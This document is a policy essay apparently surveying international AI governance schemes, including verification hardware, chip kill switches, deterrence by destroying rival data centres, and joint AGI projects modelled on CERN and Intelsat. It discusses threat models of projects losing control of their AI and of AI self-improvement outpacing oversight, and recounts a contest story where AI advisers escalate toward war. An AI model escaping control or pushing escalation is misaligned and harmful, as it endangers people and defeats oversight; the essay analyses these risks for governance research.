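| Monitors that publish a training centre's activity | Still to be built; 6 to 18 months with a crash programme |
| A sealed device on which one country's AIs inspect the other's logs, report only whether it broke a rule, and are then deleted | Does not exist |
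| Chips that stop working unless a rival country keeps sending a code | Still to be built into new chips |

A retrofit kit has to distinguish ordinary use of a model from training. One proposed method is to record the data going in and out of the chips, then rerun a sample on a computer the inspectors trust, using an approved model and approved code. If the results match, the chips were probably doing what their owner claimed. The method works only if the recorder captures all the traffic and nobody has tampered with it.

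*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. Inspectors could verify some agreements with existing equipment, but verifying rules for AI in data centres would require special monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides trusted to process confidential information. The report described this as possible within a few years of serious effort. It described verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, as much more doubtful, so the technology would probably not help the US and China check compliance with their understanding on military AI.

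In 2026 researchers were still developing components and pilot systems, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which argues for the technology. Alexander, who has recommended grants for some of this work, expected the equipment for Plan A to take one or two years. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that later monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. These costs are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest companies planned to invest in 2026. It is harder to persuade each government that the other has not put a back door in the equipment.

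### Destroying each other's compute

Plan A lets companies keep building data centres, which creates a danger if the deal fails. Kokotajlo says that companies that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because they would have many more chips. Plan A therefore calls for each side to be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. The race would then restart with roughly as much compute as before the deal.

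There are two ways to arrange this. The first is the kill switch in the table, which would let China disable new American chips by withholding a code, and let the United States do the same to new Chinese ones. Someone might hack or bypass the switch, so Plan A also suggests building the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada, within easy reach of the rival's army. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips rather than let an enemy take them. A missile attack on a data centre outside Washington would be much more likely to start a world war than sending troops to one in Mongolia.

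The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed spreading plants among countries so that nobody would gain much by seizing one, whereas Plan A puts each side's plants where its rival can seize them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI could expect rivals to sabotage it. This relies on data centres already being fairly easy to sabotage. Plan A would make them vulnerable by agreement, with less risk to people nearby.

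Tom Davidson calls the accumulated compute "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. How much danger it adds depends on how dangerous a race would be without it. If a race would almost certainly cause human extinction anyway, speeding it up does little extra harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise keep the race slow and fairly safe, the stored chips could turn a modest risk into a large one. Banned algorithms would also accumulate, and because companies would have published them, a government that left the deal could start using them immediately.

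Davidson also doubts that governments would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would have to expect to lose its own. Suppose that would cost it C, that the rival's project would do it damage D with probability p, and that destroying the data centres would certainly stop the project. Attacking is worthwhile only if

p × D > C, or p > C/D.

If C is a tenth of D, the country should act once it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of disaster. But AI would soon become a much larger part of the economy, which would raise C. If C rose to half of D, the country would tolerate a risk of almost 50 per cent before acting, so the threat would weaken in the same years that models became more dangerous.

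Kokotajlo replies that this drawback is intentional, because governments should not destroy data centres over a tariff. He accepts that a country might go ahead with a project that was probably safe, and that the others might let it. He still prefers that to the present race, because researchers would have had several years to study the risks. His comparison with having no deal is fair, but it does not show whether another deal would be better.

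Davidson's alternative is to limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve. If the deal collapsed, companies would first need time to build the data centres. *Additional research for Plan A* says that such a limit would be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable but prefers the original for two main reasons. A government can destroy chips but can't un-invent an algorithm. Safe methods may also need ten times as much compute as unsafe ones, which would be easier to supply if chips were plentiful. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Plan A also lets companies discover and publish algorithms that it then forbids them to use.

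### Who settles a dispute

Suppose a Chinese company develops an AI that keeps learning after its release, and American officials think this will make its safety training fail, but China's regulator disagrees. Under Plan A, the United States could complain, impose tariffs or threaten to destroy China's new data centres, but neither government could take the dispute to a court or put it to a vote. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It adds that bargaining rewards the stronger country, even if the other is right about the danger.

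Kokotajlo accepts that the process would be messy. He compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact. He hopes experts would gradually make more of the decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the wartime allies were fighting the same enemy, while the two governments in this example disagree about whether there is one.

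A formal procedure would not remove the problem. MIRI's draft treaty sets deadlines for complaints and inspections, but the United States and China could each block a decision against itself. But a fixed timetable would still give officials steps to take after a complaint, before they resorted to threats. Plan A could include one without creating a global regulator. For example, both countries could agree to suspend a disputed training run for 30 days while scientists from each side examined it.

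### Terms that Washington or Beijing might refuse

Kokotajlo considers total research transparency the least likely part of the plan. It would require American companies to show China how they train their models. He answers that Chinese intelligence has probably penetrated the companies already, and that Chinese developers learn a lot by copying American models. That may be true, but an American president would still find it hard to defend handing over this information and building the country's new data centres in Mongolia.

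China has its own reasons to refuse a deal. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously yet and believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds if they saw more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they decided that they could not catch up. But the further ahead the United States is, the less it wants a deal, so the period when both countries want one may be short.

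Kokotajlo expects politics to change quickly as AI improves. His example is the Trump administration, which opposed almost all AI regulation and then used export controls to stop people using Anthropic's models. This shows that a government can move fast. But the administration was acting alone against an American company, and the communication channel that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 allows no inspections.

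A reader of the launch post complained that the scenario never considers a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that American politicians might take this step if they came to believe that AI was as dangerous as Plan A claims, that it would be popular, and that the government may already have the legal power to do it.

### Evidence that regulators can misread

Officials could have a perfect record of what happened in a data centre and still not know whether the resulting model was safe. As a contributor to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* put it, the people in charge can still explain away the evidence when it appears. Kokotajlo agrees that the plan is most likely to fail this way, with regulators approving a dangerous model because they wrongly think it is safe. This would most probably happen in the first years of the deal, when regulators had the least experience.

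His remedy is to give more people a reason to object. A company's rivals would be able to read its logs and would gain from persuading a regulator that its model was dangerous, much as opposing lawyers test each other's evidence. This would probably catch some mistakes, but it would work less well when all the companies wanted permission to use the same risky method, because none would gain by pointing out the danger. Rivals might also raise so many false alarms that a regulator could ignore a real one. Kokotajlo says that anyone who is very afraid of this kind of error should prefer Plan S, which "AI 2040: Plan A" calls a serious proposal that might be better than its own.

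### Regulating at home first

Critics, including Richard Ngo, argued that domestic concerns might shape AI policy more than rivalry with China. By late July, Kokotajlo had come to wish the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. China would have more reason to believe an American offer if the United States had already accepted some of the burden.

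He also thinks there may be too little time to wait. His median estimate is that AI will take over AI research completely by the end of 2028. If that is right, a deal starting in 2029 would come too late.

His main suggestion is to limit how much of their compute AI companies use for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half. A law could require them to use at least 80 per cent to serve customers, which would cut the research and training share by more than half. Officials could check this without understanding the research. He guesses that AI progress would slow by 25 to 50 per cent, and that customers would pay slightly less because more chips would serve them.

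The usual objection is that China would catch up. Kokotajlo expects it to gain only a little, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying American work and would slow down too. That is plausible while Chinese developers follow the leaders, but less so as the gap closes and they have to find more of their own methods. Kokotajlo would open talks with China at the same time and try to agree on matching rules within weeks.

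He would also have the government track AI chips, protect whistleblowers, hire more AI experts and encourage companies to develop verification hardware. If new data centres had to be built with monitoring devices, a later deal could begin without a six-month halt to all new training.

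## A single international AI project

Plan A would allow many companies to develop AI and would rely on their rivals to watch them. Governments could instead put the most advanced work into one shared project and ban it everywhere else, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have monopolised dangerous atomic work. Inspectors could then enforce a simple rule, that any large training run outside the project is illegal. Developers inside it would have no competitor to beat, so they could stop when a test went badly. But whoever ran the project might control the most powerful technology in the world, so the project's voting rules would be unusually important.

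### Two histories of 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute held a contest for hopeful but believable accounts of a world with AGI. Entrants had to explain how their world of 2045 had kept AGI safe and under control, and to supply a timeline starting in 2022. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* reports that 144 teams from 44 countries entered and 20 teams became finalists.

In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Jackson Wagner recommends his own finalist entry, a story in which governments get better at making decisions and then use that skill to control AI. It begins with a Chinese campaign in 2024 to automate local government. Some provinces go further and combine AI research assistants with prediction markets, in which traders bet on what a policy will do. These experiments go so well that other provinces and countries copy them. By 2045 the US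 Congress mostly adjusts a set of goals, such as life expectancy and national income, and any bill that traders expect to advance them passes automatically, within some basic limits.

Better government does not prevent an arms race. In the 2030s countries rush to nationalise their leading AI laboratories and pay too little attention to safety. In 2038, American and Chinese forces around the South China Sea make ambiguous manoeuvres, and the AI systems advising each side respond to the other's by recommending ever more aggressive ones. For about a day each country believes that the other is invading. Talks end this "Flash Crash War", and in 2040 the powers adopt the Delhi Accords.

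The accords merge the leading AI projects into one research programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. Governments control the chip supply chain and suppress advanced AI research elsewhere. Inside the programme, several teams try different approaches and attack each other's work. The public can use AI of nearly human ability online but has no access to the code or hardware. Rivals accept this partly because superintelligence would change the world so much that none of them can tell what winning would mean.

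The second-prize world gives AI a larger role. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarises the entry, by researchers at two Cambridge University centres. A supercomputer called Core Central, buried in an unclaimed part of Antarctica, directs a network of AI systems that administer much of the world. A UN agency checks that Core Central takes account of different cultures and values. This arrangement is weak on the fifth task, restraining the overseers, because an AI system created the agency and some of its officers are AIs.

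Critics can fairly call such histories contrived, since the contest fixed the ending in advance. Its rules required a world in which AGI had existed for at least five years, the United States, the European Union and China were in balance, and there had been no major wars. Wagner therefore needed a war frightening enough to unite rivals but harmless enough to satisfy the judges. He has said that he was telling the most realistic story he could under unrealistic constraints, and that the real world is unlikely to be so lucky. The step from the scare to the merger is the least supported. A real scare in 2026 contributed to company pauses and a voluntary accord, but no government proposed merging the laboratories in response.

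### CERN and Intelsat

The usual model for a joint project is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. After the Second World War, European physicists were falling behind those in the United States, and few European countries could afford a large particle accelerator alone. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in 1949. The next year, the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, to support the idea. Twelve European countries signed a convention in 1953, and CERN came into being in September 1954.

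Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and sends two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists. Richer countries pay more but don't get more votes. A simple majority settles most questions, although the council tries to reach consensus. Admitting a new member requires unanimity. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

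Belfield finds two features of CERN worth copying. Its members pooled costs that none could easily bear alone, and they committed to one machine at a time, which let them build trust before spending more. He doubts that the rest of CERN's model would transfer to AI, because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. An AI project that published everything would also give its methods to outsiders. If twelve countries shared an AI project on CERN's terms, the United States would have a twelfth of the votes while probably supplying most of the chips, money and researchers.

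Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a less familiar precedent, Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in space after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit in April 1961, and the United States was ahead in communications satellites. In August 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build a system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements.

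| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1 per cent at first, and never less than 50.5 | No more than 40 per cent |
| Votes for members that joined later | 17 per cent in total | Depended on use of the system |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Members' separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

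The figures for 1964 are slightly inconsistent. If later members took their full 17 per cent and the other shares shrank in proportion, the United States' 60.1 per cent would fall to 49.9, just short of a majority. An opening share of about 61 per cent would give the stated minimum. Either way, the agreements were meant to guarantee the United States a veto.

But the United States could not make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

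The Europeans accepted these terms because they lacked the technology for a rival system and because the United States promised to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink. American officials cared most about the early choices, especially what kind of satellite to build, and were willing to give up influence later to make them. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969. It later lost ground to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

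A turning point came in 1961, when American officials were divided over who should own the new satellite system. The telephone company AT&T had already told regulators that it planned its own network. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation to be slow. If its view had prevailed, AT&T would probably have built a private network serving mainly rich countries. That would have been a small change under the minimal-rewrite rule. The episode suggests that governments have their best chance to choose a joint project before a company has built the whole system, but in frontier AI several companies already have large systems running.

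### Who would have the deciding vote

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a complete monopoly. Member countries would ban training runs above a set size, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, everywhere except at one highly secure site in a neutral location such as Singapore. Researchers there would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable models that they could prove safe. They would attempt stronger models only after succeeding, and if the proof failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries.

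*Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, and they explicitly set aside whether governments would agree. They expect the United States and a few other countries to pass national bans first and then join those bans in a treaty.

Belfield, who also proposed an International AI Agency, says much more clearly who would be in charge. His project would be a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The United States would consult the others and then decide. Allies would contribute money, chips, talent and electricity, and their main protection would be the right to leave. The partnership would start with a single training run and grow if that went well. Eventually it could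 absorb the remaining private projects by getting first claim on the newest chips.

In Belfield's own judgement, an allied project ranks above a purely American one and a private one on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, but last on feasibility. Allies' right to leave the project may weaken over time, because an ally that left early would take valuable resources with it, while one that left after the project had built AGI might lose more than the project did.

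Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt Intelsat. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares. Eight other founding countries would hold 15 per cent between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. China could join later. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would not be a founder, in the hope that this would make China more likely to join.

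Votes would be allocated by share, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what goals to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently order one alone, as long as it complied with a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the vote.

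The two-thirds rule has a flaw. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. But companies and individuals would not get votes with their shares. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would have

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent

of them, which is more than two-thirds. The founders' agreement would then be the only check on American control of major decisions, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that condition out. A cap on the American vote, like the one Intelsat adopted in 1973, would fix this, but it would also make the plan harder to sell in Washington.

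Forethought suggests that the other democracies agree among themselves before approaching the United States. They could offer to share costs and secure the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold equipment, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This monopoly gives allies more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964. The proposal also mentions a threat to supply China instead, but that could easily destroy the trust a joint project needs.

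### The danger of having only one

The main objection is that a single project concentrates power and removes the rivals who could check it. Belfield acknowledges that his plan would reduce the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". For this reason, *Should there be just one western AGI project* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging them would probably do more harm than good. Merging would remove the rival companies that Plan A relies on to read each other's logs.

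A purely American project would be the most worrying version. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) says the government might be able to take direct control of development under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president give orders to private companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that an American monopoly intended to keep superintelligence away from foreign dictators could empower a dictator in the United States.

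Adding more countries reduces that danger but may not remove it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member country. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* explains that this could happen if AI rapidly improved itself inside the project without much outside help, which could put the project well ahead of the rest of the world. Its members might then be unable to enforce the treaty that created it.

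Supporters can reply that it hardly matters who owns the project if the AI takes control. The choice therefore depends on which danger is larger. Suppose four competing projects each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 per cent.

A single project would carry the 5 per cent risk of losing control of its AI only once, but its leaders might use the AI to seize power in a way that competition would have prevented. If m is the chance of this happening given that the project keeps control, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95m. This equals the four projects' 18.5 per cent when m is about 14 per cent, so anyone who thinks m is higher should prefer the four projects.

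This leaves out a good deal. A race would probably make each of the four projects more careless, which strengthens the case for merging. Competition might also fail to prevent a seizure of power, since one company or country could win the race outright. On the other hand, the projects' risks might not be independent, because all four could rely on the same faulty method.

### Locks, keys and other safeguards

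Forethought proposes making the project physically hard to steal from its members. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. The project would also have to train its models not to be loyal to any one country or person.

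These measures are better than voting rules alone, because a government that ignored a vote would still have to get past the locks. But a model has to be unlocked in some form before chips can run it, so soldiers who seized a working data centre might be able to copy the weights unless the chips themselves kept them sealed. The founders might also be reluctant to use the shutdown switches once their economies depended on the project's AI, as Davidson argued about Plan A's threats.

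The safeguards could also weaken when the treaty is renegotiated. Forethought's treaty, like Intelsat's first agreements, is interim, and members would negotiate a permanent version within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. When the United States agreed in 1964 to renegotiate Intelsat's terms, it expected its lead to shrink. A country that had just gained a dominant share of AGI might expect its lead to grow, and would have much less reason to give up votes. Other countries that want the American share to shrink eventually would do better to write the reduction into the first treaty.

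Belfield relies more on ordinary politics. He wants Congress and the courts to supervise the project, strong protection for whistleblowers, and a culture in which staff can challenge official assumptions. Strict security conflicts with these safeguards. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide scientists into separate groups, monitor their private lives and threaten prison for anyone who revealed secrets. Such rules make theft less likely, but they also make it harder for the public to learn if the project is being misused. An exception for reporting misuse to courts and legislators would help.

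A single project might fail to keep its work secret anyway. One reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* wrote in a forum discussion that it could be impossible to stop the technology spreading from a project with several member countries, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, the British scientist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. Hausenloy and colleagues consider splitting the work among a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would restore some of the variety that a monopoly loses but would also give spies more targets.

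The largest problem with the Intelsat model is China. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and launched a small rival in 1971, which did Intelsat little harm, but even a small rival AI project could lose control of its system. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, and would instead let China verify some of what the allied project was doing. That might calm Chinese fears of a surprise attack, but it would not stop China from building its own system.

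Rendall and colleagues expect an international monopoly to face some of the obstacles that the control of atomic energy faced. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if all more ambitious plans fail, because whichever country deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. Governments could start this research without agreeing on who should own the project or how to count votes. They would still have to choose the research carefully, since Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller, safer model could also make the largest models much more powerful.
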